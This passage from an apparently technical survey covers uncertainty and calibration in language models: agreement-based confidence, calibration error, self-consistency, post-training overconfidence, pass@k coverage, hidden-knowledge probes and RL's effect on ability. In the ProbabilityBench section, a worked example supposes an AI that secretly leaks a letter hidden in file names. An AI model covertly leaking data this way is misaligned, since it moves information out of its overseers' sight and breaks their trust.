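Longer answers can contain clues about why they disagree. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes named Robert Borden, adding that he served until July, and sometimes named Arthur Meighen, adding that he took office in July. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives such answers to a second model, which attributes the disagreement to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge or both. This method depends on the answers containing such clues, so it should work less well on one-word answers.

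Nan and colleagues had no correct labels to compare with these verdicts, so they clarified each question and measured how much the entropy of new answers fell. For Llama-3-8B on AmbigQA, it fell by 37% for questions labelled ambiguous, 28% for those labelled as both, and 24% for those labelled as knowledge gaps. This is the expected order, but if the labels had separated the questions cleanly, entropy would hardly have fallen for the knowledge gaps. Some of the fall probably has nothing to do with clarification, because the test included only questions whose first ten answers were unusually scattered, and another ten would tend to be less scattered even if the question stayed the same. With GPT-3.5 on elementary science questions, the figures were 28%, 24% and 24%, so the labels barely predicted how much entropy fell.

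The second model can also identify the missing fact. Nan and colleagues searched the web for an explanation of that fact and added it to the prompt, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on difficult physics questions from 30% to 72%. This gain doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right, because a passage on the general topic might also have helped.

### Adding an ambiguity label to an error predictor

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, don't try to split the uncertainty. They train a classifier to estimate the probability a that a question is ambiguous, and two error predictors, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones. The final score is a weighted average:

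score = (1 − a) × (score for clear questions) + a × (score for ambiguous questions)

The same entropy can then be a warning on a clear question but normal on an ambiguous one. The method needs labelled examples of ambiguous questions for training and a classifier that can recognise new ones, but the classifier's AUROC on that task was only 0.61 to 0.73.

Error prediction improved anyway. For Qwen3-14B, the prediction rejection ratio of semantic entropy rose from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA. The true ambiguity labels helped less than the classifier's estimates, giving only 0.47 and 0.67. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that this is because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The classifier may also pick up other signs that an answer is wrong. A predictor that already combined six uncertainty scores gained little, rising from 0.56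 to 0.57 on AmbigQA and from 0.79 to 0.80 on TriviaQA, which fits that explanation. All these figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose their settings on the same questions they report.

One of their examples shows how sensitive the result can be. Asked how many levels *Pac-Man* has, a model could correctly say 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. Using semantic entropy alone, the predictor gave the model's answer a 74% chance of being wrong. A variant that adjusts the score for ambiguity lowered this to 0%, although the classifier rated this question's ambiguity at 0.53, only slightly above the 0.44 it gave a clear question about the number of lines in a sonnet.

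### Questions with exactly known probabilities

All of these tests have to estimate the true distribution or do without it, because real data usually provide only one outcome per case. If a company had a 30% chance of default and did default, a forecast of 90% would look better than the correct one of 30%. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ProbabilityBench* by inventing the worlds that their questions describe. They write the rules that produce each outcome, reveal part of the information in a short memo, and calculate the exact probability given that memo.

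In one of these worlds, an AI may have leaked a secret letter by hiding it at a fixed position in a file name. It does so half the time, and otherwise the letter there is random. Suppose the memo reveals that the secret is one of the eight letters from a to h, and the letter at that position is h. The chance of an h is 1/8 if the AI hid the secret and 1/26 if it didn't, so the probability of a leak is

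(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/26) = 0.765

Even a perfect reader of the memo would have this uncertainty, so it is aleatoric. The memo doesn't indicate which position matters, and models have to infer it from example memos with known outcomes. Any distance between a model's stated probability and 0.765 is therefore the model's error. Dai and colleagues measure this error with the KL divergence from the equation above, but they know the true distribution exactly. For the company with a 30% chance of default, a forecast of 30% has a divergence of 0 and a forecast of 90% has a divergence of 1.5 bits, whether or not the company defaults.

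The other two worlds concern peer review and corporate default. Of 16 models that saw 25 examples per case, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the remaining two worlds. More examples didn't always help. In peer review, GPT-5.6 Luna's average divergence rose from 0.20 nats with no examples to 0.41 nats with 50.

Because the true probabilities were known, Dai and colleagues could also test two standard methods of estimating the lowest error rate any predictor could achieve. The estimates were often too high in the peer-review and default worlds, even with 4,000 cases. On real data, where the true probabilities are unknown, nobody could detect such an overestimate, and it would make a model's avoidable errors look like unavoidable uncertainty.

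ProbabilityBench scores the probabilities that models state for yes-or-no outcomes, not the spread of their sampled answers, so it doesn't test semantic entropy. Its memos also follow fixed templates, which make the exact calculation possible but leave out the ambiguous wording that causes much of the difficulty in ordinary questions.

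## Checking whether answer frequencies match accuracy

When seven of ten samples name Canberra, the top share of 70% measures how often the model gives that answer, not the probability that the answer is correct. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* uses the term "sampling faithfulness" for the assumption that a model's answer frequencies equal its degrees of belief. Researchers who treat agreement as confidence usually rely on this assumption without stating it.

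We can use an answer key to check whether a model's top shares are calibrated, meaning that they match its accuracy, even though we can't observe its degrees of belief directly.

### Sorting questions by confidence

The check has five steps:

1. Draw the same number of samples for each of many questions with known answers.
2. Group the samples by meaning.
3. For each question, record the top share as the confidence, and note whether the most common answer is right.
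4. Sort the questions into bins by confidence.
5. In each bin, compare the average confidence with the share of questions answered correctly.

Here is an invented result for 100 questions:

| Top share | Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

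The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

In this example it is 0.12. The model's overall confidence of 0.68 exceeds its overall accuracy of 0.58 by only 0.10, because the model is underconfident in the lowest bin, which partly offsets its overconfidence in the others. The gap of 0.15 in the third bin could be due to chance, since accuracy measured on 20 questions has a standard error of about 0.11. The gap in the top bin is about three standard errors, so it is probably real.

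Too few samples can make a calibrated model look overconfident, because they inflate the share of the most common answer. With two equally likely answers, even 50 samples give an average top share of 0.56 instead of 0.5. A grader that rejects correct paraphrases also makes the model look overconfident, because it lowers the measured accuracy. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* points out that researchers compare results across studies even though some studies require an exact match with the reference answer and others accept any answer with the same meaning.

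### Majority voting and small top shares

Researchers used the most common answer to improve accuracy before they studied its share of the sampled answers as a measure of confidence. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning 40 times per question and kept the most common final answer. This method, *self-consistency*, raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones.

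The most common answer can be right even when its share is small. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of 14 wrong answers 5% of the time. In 40 samples, the right answer appears about 12 times and each wrong answer about twice, so the most common answer is almost always right. If every question were like this, the model would be extremely underconfident, because its confidence would be about 0.3 while the accuracy of its most common answer would be close to 100%.

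Voting lowers accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 45% of the time and a single wrong answer 55% of the time, a majority vote among 41 samples is right only about 26% of the time. With more samples, that figure falls towards zero.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measures how often voting lowers the chance of a right answer on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting among 64 samples did so on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because the gains on other questions outweighed the losses. The 57% and 66% figures include every loss, however small, even on questions that the model nearly always got wrong anyway.

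High agreement was also a poor sign of accuracy. In the bin with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right on 52.5% of questions for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Token probabilities did not help choose among the samples for a question. Even when one of Qwen's samples differed from the most common answer, its answer letter was typically at least 700 million times as probable as the next most probable letter, given the reasoning that preceded it.

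### Base models that answer directly

Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple ran more than 650 calibration tests on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions each from GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct (harder mathematics problems), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (difficult factual questions). For each question, they put five solved examples in the prompt and drew 50 samples at temperature 1. The examples led the model to answer in a few words, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after writing out its reasoning. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of the expected calibration error, which avoids sharp boundaries between bins.

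| | Answers directly | Reasons first (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Well calibrated in nearly every test | Underconfident |
| Post-trained models | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct |

Among base models that answered directly, calibration didn't depend on ability. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, since a weak model can be calibrated if its answers vary widely on the questions it gets wrong.

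The same base models were calibrated on mathematical questions when they answered immediately, so mathematics itself did not cause the miscalibration. When they reasoned first on GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the sampled answers, as in the example with 14 wrong answers.

### Why training could produce calibration

Nobody trains base models to make their answer frequencies match their accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration is a by-product of learning to predict text. Training penalises a base model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that on some set of questions the model's top share is 0.7, but its most common answer is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that answer's probability to 0.6, and scaling up all the others from a total of 0.3 to 0.4,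 would change the average penalty by

0.6 × ln(0.7 / 0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.3 / 0.4) = −0.023 nats

The penalty falls, so the miscalibrated model was missing an easy improvement. Making this adjustment doesn't require knowing which answers are wrong, only how confident the model is. The full argument has three steps:

1. A model is perfectly calibrated, in the sense used here, exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this.
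2. Training removes any error that the model can easily learn to correct. This is an assumption, though earlier work proved a weaker version of it.
3. The correction is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answer distribution before it starts writing. A model that writes one token at a time has to change the probability of its very first token to make "Paris" a less likely answer overall. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small calculation can produce the right token probabilities, given a running estimate of the chance that the answer will end up in the largest meaning group. This proves that a simple correction exists, but not that training will find it.

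The argument as a whole is therefore a conjecture, although parts of it are proved. The argument requires only that the model can predict which answers it is likely to give, not which one is right.

This explanation also predicts where calibration could fail. A model that reasons through a hard problem usually can't predict its final answer in advance, so the third step fails. Reinforcement learning rewards something other than accurate text prediction, so the first step no longer applies. Calibration could also fail when the questions don't resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, because its questions are based on common misconceptions.

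### Testing the explanation

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to separate the effects of two kinds of post-training. The first was the base model. The second was also trained to imitate example answers, which uses the same penalty as ordinary text prediction. The third went through that stage and then *direct preference optimisation*, which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The third version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This suggests that the training objective matters more than whether a model has had any post-training, but the comparison covers only one family of models, and the third version also had more training than the others.

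They also tested whether models that can predict their own answers are better calibrated. They attached an *adapter*, a small set of extra trainable weights, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models. They sampled 50 answers per question from the original model and trained the adapter to give those answers immediately, skipping the reasoning even on prompts that called for it. Training required no answer key because the target was the model's own distribution of answers, including its mistakes. They then measured the KL divergence between the adapter's distribution and the original model's on 2,000 held-out GSM8K questions. A larger divergence means the model's answers are harder to predict.

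Testing five models with three answer styles gave 15 cases. The cases with a small distance also had low calibration error, as the explanation predicts. Most of the cases with a large distance and high error involved reasoning, so some other difference between reasoning and answering directly might explain much of the pattern. One case is harder to explain that way, because the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a large distance and high error even when it answered directly in a sentence.

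### How post-training makes models overconfident

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. They read the probabilities of the four option letters instead of drawing samples. When a model answers with one letter and no reasoning, each letter's share of samples drawn at temperature 1 approaches its probability as the number of samples grows.

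Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but raised calibration error by 0.13. Putting the question in the chat format that post-trained models normally use added another 0.03 to the error. The total increase varied greatly between models. Calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

Rewards for correct answers may contribute to the problem. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, point out that these rewards give every wrong answer zero, whether the model's wrong answers are the same or different. The model can therefore learn to repeat one wrong answer, which looks as certain as a right one. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training Qwen3-8B with such rewards raised its average confidence, and a measure of overconfidence on competition mathematics rose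 from 0.312 to 0.362.

Yu and colleagues found less harm when they trained three models that had already learned to follow instructions. The average calibration error over four question sets barely changed. It rose from 0.17 to 0.19 for the first model, stayed at 0.26 for the second and rose from 0.20 to 0.21 for the third. They measured confidence as e^(−SE), where SE is semantic entropy in nats, instead of using the top share. For the running example, this gives 0.45 instead of 0.7, so their errors are not directly comparable with those of Nakkiran and colleagues.

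Their remedy adds a bonus to the reward. The bonus is the fraction of the other samples that match the answer if it is right, or that differ from it if it is wrong. Suppose four of eight samples give the right answer A, three give a wrong answer B and one gives another wrong answer C. Each A matches three of the seven other samples and gets a bonus of 3/7. Each B differs from five and gets 5/7, while C differs from all seven and gets 1. With equal weight on correctness and the bonus, the total rewards are 1.43 for A, 0.71 for B and 1 for C, so the repeated wrong answer gets the lowest reward.

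This training cut the average calibration error to between 0.11 and 0.13 for the three models, and average accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the accuracy from training on correctness alone. The correctness reward was essential because scattered wrong answers also receive a high bonus. When Yu and colleagues used only the bonus, one model's accuracy fell to about 3%.

### Good ranking and poor calibration

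A score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the top share is 0.9 for every right answer and 0.8 for every wrong one. The AUROC is then 1, but the calibration error is 0.45. Yu and colleagues found that the agreement-based score for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.84 but a calibration error of 0.31 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They found the opposite pattern on TriviaQA, where a version of Mistral-7B trained to state its confidence had a calibration error of only 0.06 but an AUROC of 0.69.

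Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Using the invented table above, a developer could report 75% whenever the top share is around 0.95. Applying one increasing function to every score like this doesn't change the AUROC, so it can't fix a score that ranks answers badly.

This kind of correction may also fail on new questions, because calibration depends on the question set. A model could be overconfident about chemistry and underconfident about history but still look calibrated on a mixture of the two.

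*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* reports a test of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 SimpleQA questions. The share of 16 samples that agreed with an answer separated correct from incorrect answers better than the confidence the model stated in words, with an AUROC of 0.825 compared with 0.559. But this share was poorly calibrated. Its root-mean-square calibration error, which gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, was 0.251.

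The top shares were also inconsistent with a rule of probability. To name the birthplace of a film's director, a model has to identify the director and then recall where that person was born. Its confidence in the full answer should be no higher than its confidence in the birthplace when it is given the director's name. On 31% of two-step questions, the top share was higher for the full question than for the second step alone. Some of these violations are probably noise, because 16 samples give only a rough estimate of each share.

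### Agreement and accuracy in commercial models

The 48% error rate among GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers, mentioned earlier, comes from Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. The full study covers 265,000 samples that 53 people had drawn from three OpenAI models. These are the results for GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Average top share | Most common answer right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
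| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.80 | 52% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | 0.79 | 58% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.41 |

The largest model gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than the mini version. The rows cover somewhat different questions, but on the same questions as GPT-4.1, the mini version had an average top share of 0.82 and was right 52% of the time. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed model versions. The average top shares were again 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for the mini version, and both models were right 48% of the time.

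Reasoning improved calibration here but worsened it for base models in the tests by Nakkiran and colleagues. The two results are compatible. Reasoning raised the mini model's accuracy but hardly changed its top share. That narrows the gap between top share and accuracy for an overconfident model, but it would make a calibrated model underconfident.

A high top share on a multiple-choice question can partly reflect a preference for an option's letter rather than its content. When Ding reordered the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer stayed the same across all the orders on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1's on 56%.

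A smaller check on three Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 questions, found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least eight of the ten samples on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the answers with that much agreement were wrong. The prompts asked for a direct answer and may not represent normal use, since Opus got only 58% of the questions right overall, which is low for that model.

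Ding found agreement more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. When sampling stopped once a consensus had formed, the average number of samples fell from 50 to about 20, and the error rate of the final answers stayed the same.

Other uncertainty scores are no more dependable across tasks. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 of them on three older open models and four tasks, including answering factual questions and staying faithful to a supplied document. They compared the rankings of the scores using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the same model on different tasks, the average τ was only 0.09 to 0.13, so the best score for one task is a poor guide to which will work on another. On the document task with Llama-2-13B, counting the tokens in the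 response had an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the 46 scores.

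## Looking for knowledge that one answer does not show

A model may give the right answer to a question only once in a hundred samples. A single sample will usually miss it, and so will a majority vote, because the most common answer is wrong. Researchers usually look for such answers by measuring coverage, the share of questions on which at least one of k samples is right.

An answer with a probability of 1% has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of appearing at least once in 100 samples. The chance that all k samples are right is often written pass^k. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of getting eight in a row right.

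### Estimating both measures

In practice nobody knows the true probability. A researcher draws n samples, finds that c of them are right, and wants the coverage for some k no larger than n. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, give unbiased estimators of both measures, which they trace to work from 2021 and 2024:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

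C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose only wrong ones. The first formula is therefore the share of all sets of k samples that contain at least one right answer. In the running example, seven of ten samples name Canberra. There are 120 ways to choose three samples. In one of these sets no sample names Canberra, and in 35 all three do. So pass@3 is 119/120, or 0.99, and pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.29.

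Putting the observed share straight into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ underestimates coverage on average. If a researcher draws 100 samples to estimate coverage at k = 100 for the answer with a probability of 1%, this method gives about 0.47 on average, while the true value is 0.63. The unbiased estimator is correct on average, but for a single question with n = k samples it can only be 0 or 1. It becomes informative when n is much larger than k or when the researcher averages over many questions.

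### When high coverage comes from guessing

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) fitted a simple curve to the growth of coverage:

log(coverage) ≈ a × kᵇ

Here a and b are fitted numbers, both negative when coverage rises towards 100%. In one of the larger gains, Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of a set of competition mathematics problems with one attempt per problem and 57% with 10,000 attempts. A curve of this form through those two points would give about 16% at 100 attempts.

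High coverage may mean that even tiny models have a great deal of hidden ability, or it may come from lucky guesses, which are more likely when few answers are possible. Random guessing on a question with four options has a coverage of 94% after ten attempts. Many mathematics problems have small whole numbers as answers, so a model can also get them right by guessing.

In *Keep Guessing?* (2024), Yona, Honovich and colleagues measured how much of the coverage guessing could explain. Their baseline submits the k most common answers in the training set, regardless of the problem. On 128 of the same mathematics problems, 1,000 such guesses included the correct answer for 73%, compared with 97% for 1,000 samples from Llama-3-70B. Ten samples from the model followed by 990 common answers reached 91%, so most of the model's advantage over guessing came from its first ten samples.

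They correct for guessing with a normalised coverage:

(model's coverage − guessing coverage) / (1 − guessing coverage)

For Llama-3-70B, this score is (0.97 − 0.73) / 0.27, or 0.89. Every Pythia model scored below zero. When Yona and colleagues read ten correct answers from Pythia-12B, they found faulty reasoning behind nine of them.

The comparison puts the models at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the baseline never repeats a guess, whereas a model's 1,000 samples may contain far fewer than 1,000 different answers. A model could score below the baseline and still have solved some problems properly. The baseline is also difficult to build for questions with long or open answers.

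Another way to correct for lucky guesses is to grade the reasoning as well as the answer. To save work, researchers can check the reasoning by hand only on problems the model rarely solves, where luck matters most. They can also choose tasks on which guessing rarely works, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests.

Tests can be wrong too. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* points out that more attempts can't lower the chance that a wrong solution passes an imperfect check. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are right and pass, and 5% are wrong but pass. If the model keeps trying until a program passes, that program is right only two times in three, however many attempts the user allows.

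### Answers that rank first but never appear

Coverage can also understate what a model has learned, because the model may contain internal traces of an answer that never appears in its output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this gap, which they call hidden knowledge.

They define knowing a fact as ranking right answers above wrong ones. Given a method that scores each candidate answer to a question, the degree of knowledge is

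K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

K works like an AUROC calculated within one question. By this definition, a model knows a fact perfectly if K = 1. K depends on the scoring method, so a model can know a fact by one method but not by another. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which K for a scoring method that uses the model's internal states exceeds K for every method that uses only its token probabilities.

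Gekhman and colleagues tested three outward scores. Two measure how probable the answer is as a response to the question, one with an adjustment for length and one without. For the third, they showed the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and measured the probability that it would answer yes. The internal score came from a linear classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's hidden state after processing the question and answer.

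One of their examples asks which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B:

| Candidate | Right? | Probability as a response | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 0.002 |
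| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two right candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. By probability, "Volvo" scores higher than three of the wrong candidates and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. By the internal score, both score higher than all four, so K is 1, even though "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples. This counts as perfect knowledge even though the classifier gave its top-scoring answer less than a 50% chance of being right.

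The full experiment tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each on about 1,700 questions asking for a person's spouse, a product's maker, a book's author or a musician's record label. Gekhman and colleagues chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess and each question has only one correct answer. For every question, they collected the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and another model compared each with the reference answer. If the reference answer was not among them, they added it to the candidates.

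The internal score gave a higher average K than any outward score in all 12 combinations of model and topic. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

Every sampled answer was wrong on 56% of the questions. On 9% of all questions, the internal score ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model had never generated it. The share was still 7.2% when counting only questions where no right answer had appeared in any wording and the reference answer had a probability below 1%.

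For these questions, sampling more answers is a poor way to get the correct one. Gekhman and colleagues picked the candidate with the highest internal score from each set of samples, which raised average accuracy from 21.2% for greedy answers to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the true answer had always been among the candidates. Choosing a right answer whenever one was sampled would have given 44.3%, so the models also produced many right answers that the classifier did not pick, though some of those may have been lucky guesses.

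### Whether the scorer adds the knowledge

The obvious objection is that the classifier learned a pattern in the question set, not something stored in the model. It was trained on 2,000 questions with marked answers, and it could have learned, for example, that certain record labels are the correct answer more often than others.

Gekhman and colleagues kept the test questions out of the training set. For marriages, they also made sure that no one named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. The classifier is linear, which limits what it can compute on its own. Training it on half as many questions gave nearly the same performance. They trained it only on questions that the model's greedy answer got right, and paired that answer with a wrong one to the same question, so the classifier had to tell right answers from wrong ones instead of just recognising easy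 questions.

This training method also makes it unlikely that the classifier just learned to prefer probable answers, because it would then have given very low ranks to answers that never appeared. It is harder to rule out that the classifier learned to favour answers written in the style of the reference, because the right answers in training matched the reference wording exactly.

Other studies give mixed evidence about what such classifiers detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored associations, and that wrong answers based on strong associations can arise in almost the same way as right ones. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states carry private information about whether its answer is right. On questions where models disagreed, the model's own hidden states gave an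 advantage of about 5% for factual knowledge and none for mathematical reasoning.

Even without a trained scorer, ranking answers by asking the model whether each was correct worked better than ranking them by the model's probability of producing them. This held for every combination of model and topic, so these models can recognise some correct answers that they rarely produce.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, did not use trained scorers. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the passage leading up to each fact. They counted a fact as encoded if the model usually completed it correctly in at least one of two such tests, and as known only if the model usually answered all four ordinary questions about it correctly. Two of the four questions were reversed. For example, if the direct question was at which club a certain band played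 its first gig, the reverse question was which band played its first gig at that club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% of them without reasoning. Across the models, reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known.

The definitions create some of this gap, because a model encodes a fact if it passes one test out of two but knows it only if it passes four out of four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%. The original passage may also contain clues that help a model infer the answer. Still, the models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but not when the questions were multiple-choice, which points to a problem of recall.

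*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a much smaller hint, giving the model only the first token of the right answer and letting it produce the rest. As a control, it tries the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type and prior probability.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Coverage is also central to a dispute about training. In the reinforcement learning now common for reasoning models, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. This reliably raises accuracy on a single attempt, but researchers disagree about whether the model learns to solve new problems or only becomes more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes.

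Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

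The starting models solved almost every problem that the trained models solved. They also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training concentrates probability on reasoning the starting models could already produce. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise coverage at every number of attempts.

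The training method may explain this. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries and gets eight attempts at it during a training step, the chance of at least one success is 0.8%, so there is almost never a correct answer to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model therefore needs some outside help with problems at the edge of its ability before it can learn from rewards. Training also makes approaches that succeed on other problems more likely, which can make the rare approach that a hard problem needs even less likely.

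Oh and colleagues found the same pattern in agents, which have to use tools over many steps and so can rarely succeed by luck. They compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three benchmarks. The clearest case was Gemma-4-31B on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, with 128 attempts per task:

| Tasks | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0% | 26% |
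| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44% |

Post-training moved the model from the coin-flip pattern in the earlier two-model example towards the all-or-nothing one. The base model gained more from 128 attempts than the post-trained one in 36 of 42 comparisons, by a measure of how much extra attempts help. Reinforcement learning may not be responsible for all of the change, because these models had been through several kinds of post-training. Oh and colleagues also gave the base models special prompts and more forgiving tool formats, and switched off the post-trained models' reasoning in the main comparison.

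One reply to Yue and colleagues is that coverage rewards lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as right only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct, and reported that reinforcement learning then helped at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation on GSM8K, but harder benchmarks gave them fewer cases to check. Their programming results are also hard to explain by guessing.

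Other replies report cases in which coverage grew:

- *KARL* (2026) trained a model on search tasks until its best score in two attempts exceeded the original model's best in sixteen. Sixteen attempts may be too few to settle the matter, since Yue and colleagues often needed tens or hundreds before the original model caught up.
- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that had not yet studied worked solutions, and coverage at 32 attempts rose along with single-attempt accuracy. Its explanation for the usual pattern is that earlier training on solutions has already taught the model most of what it could discover.
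- *Ring-Zero* (2026) followed the training of a model with a trillion parameters. Coverage at 1,024 attempts rose at first and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. Some of the early rise could come from learning the required answer format.

Chess is easier to study closely because a program can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, then on examples of reasoning, and then with reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning made the models more likely to choose correct moves they already tended to choose. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the models had almost never chosen, but it also made wrong moves more likely. Coverage at 16 attempts stayed nearly flat for the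 larger models, which is consistent with a mix of gains and losses.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) studied 20 released models that already wrote out long reasoning before their reinforcement learning began. Yang divided each change in single-attempt accuracy into three parts: finishing within the token limit more often, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. Most of the change came from finishing when the token limit was tight, and from being right more often when the limit was high enough.

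After subtracting the problems that only the starting model solved, Yang found that newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yang also resampled or read the answers to the 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, and just 3.5% of these cases held up. Eight attempts can easily miss an ability by chance, so a comparison based on so few should include this kind of recheck.

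Even many failures can't prove that an ability is missing. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collected problems that base models were unlikely to solve in 1,024 attempts, and found that several models trained with reinforcement learning did not substantially extend what their base models could do. But after 1,024 failures, the chance of success on one attempt could still be about 0.3%. If training raised a one-in-a-million chance to one in two, users would see a new ability, just as they would if the original chance had been zero, and no practical number of samples from the base model would distinguish the two cases.

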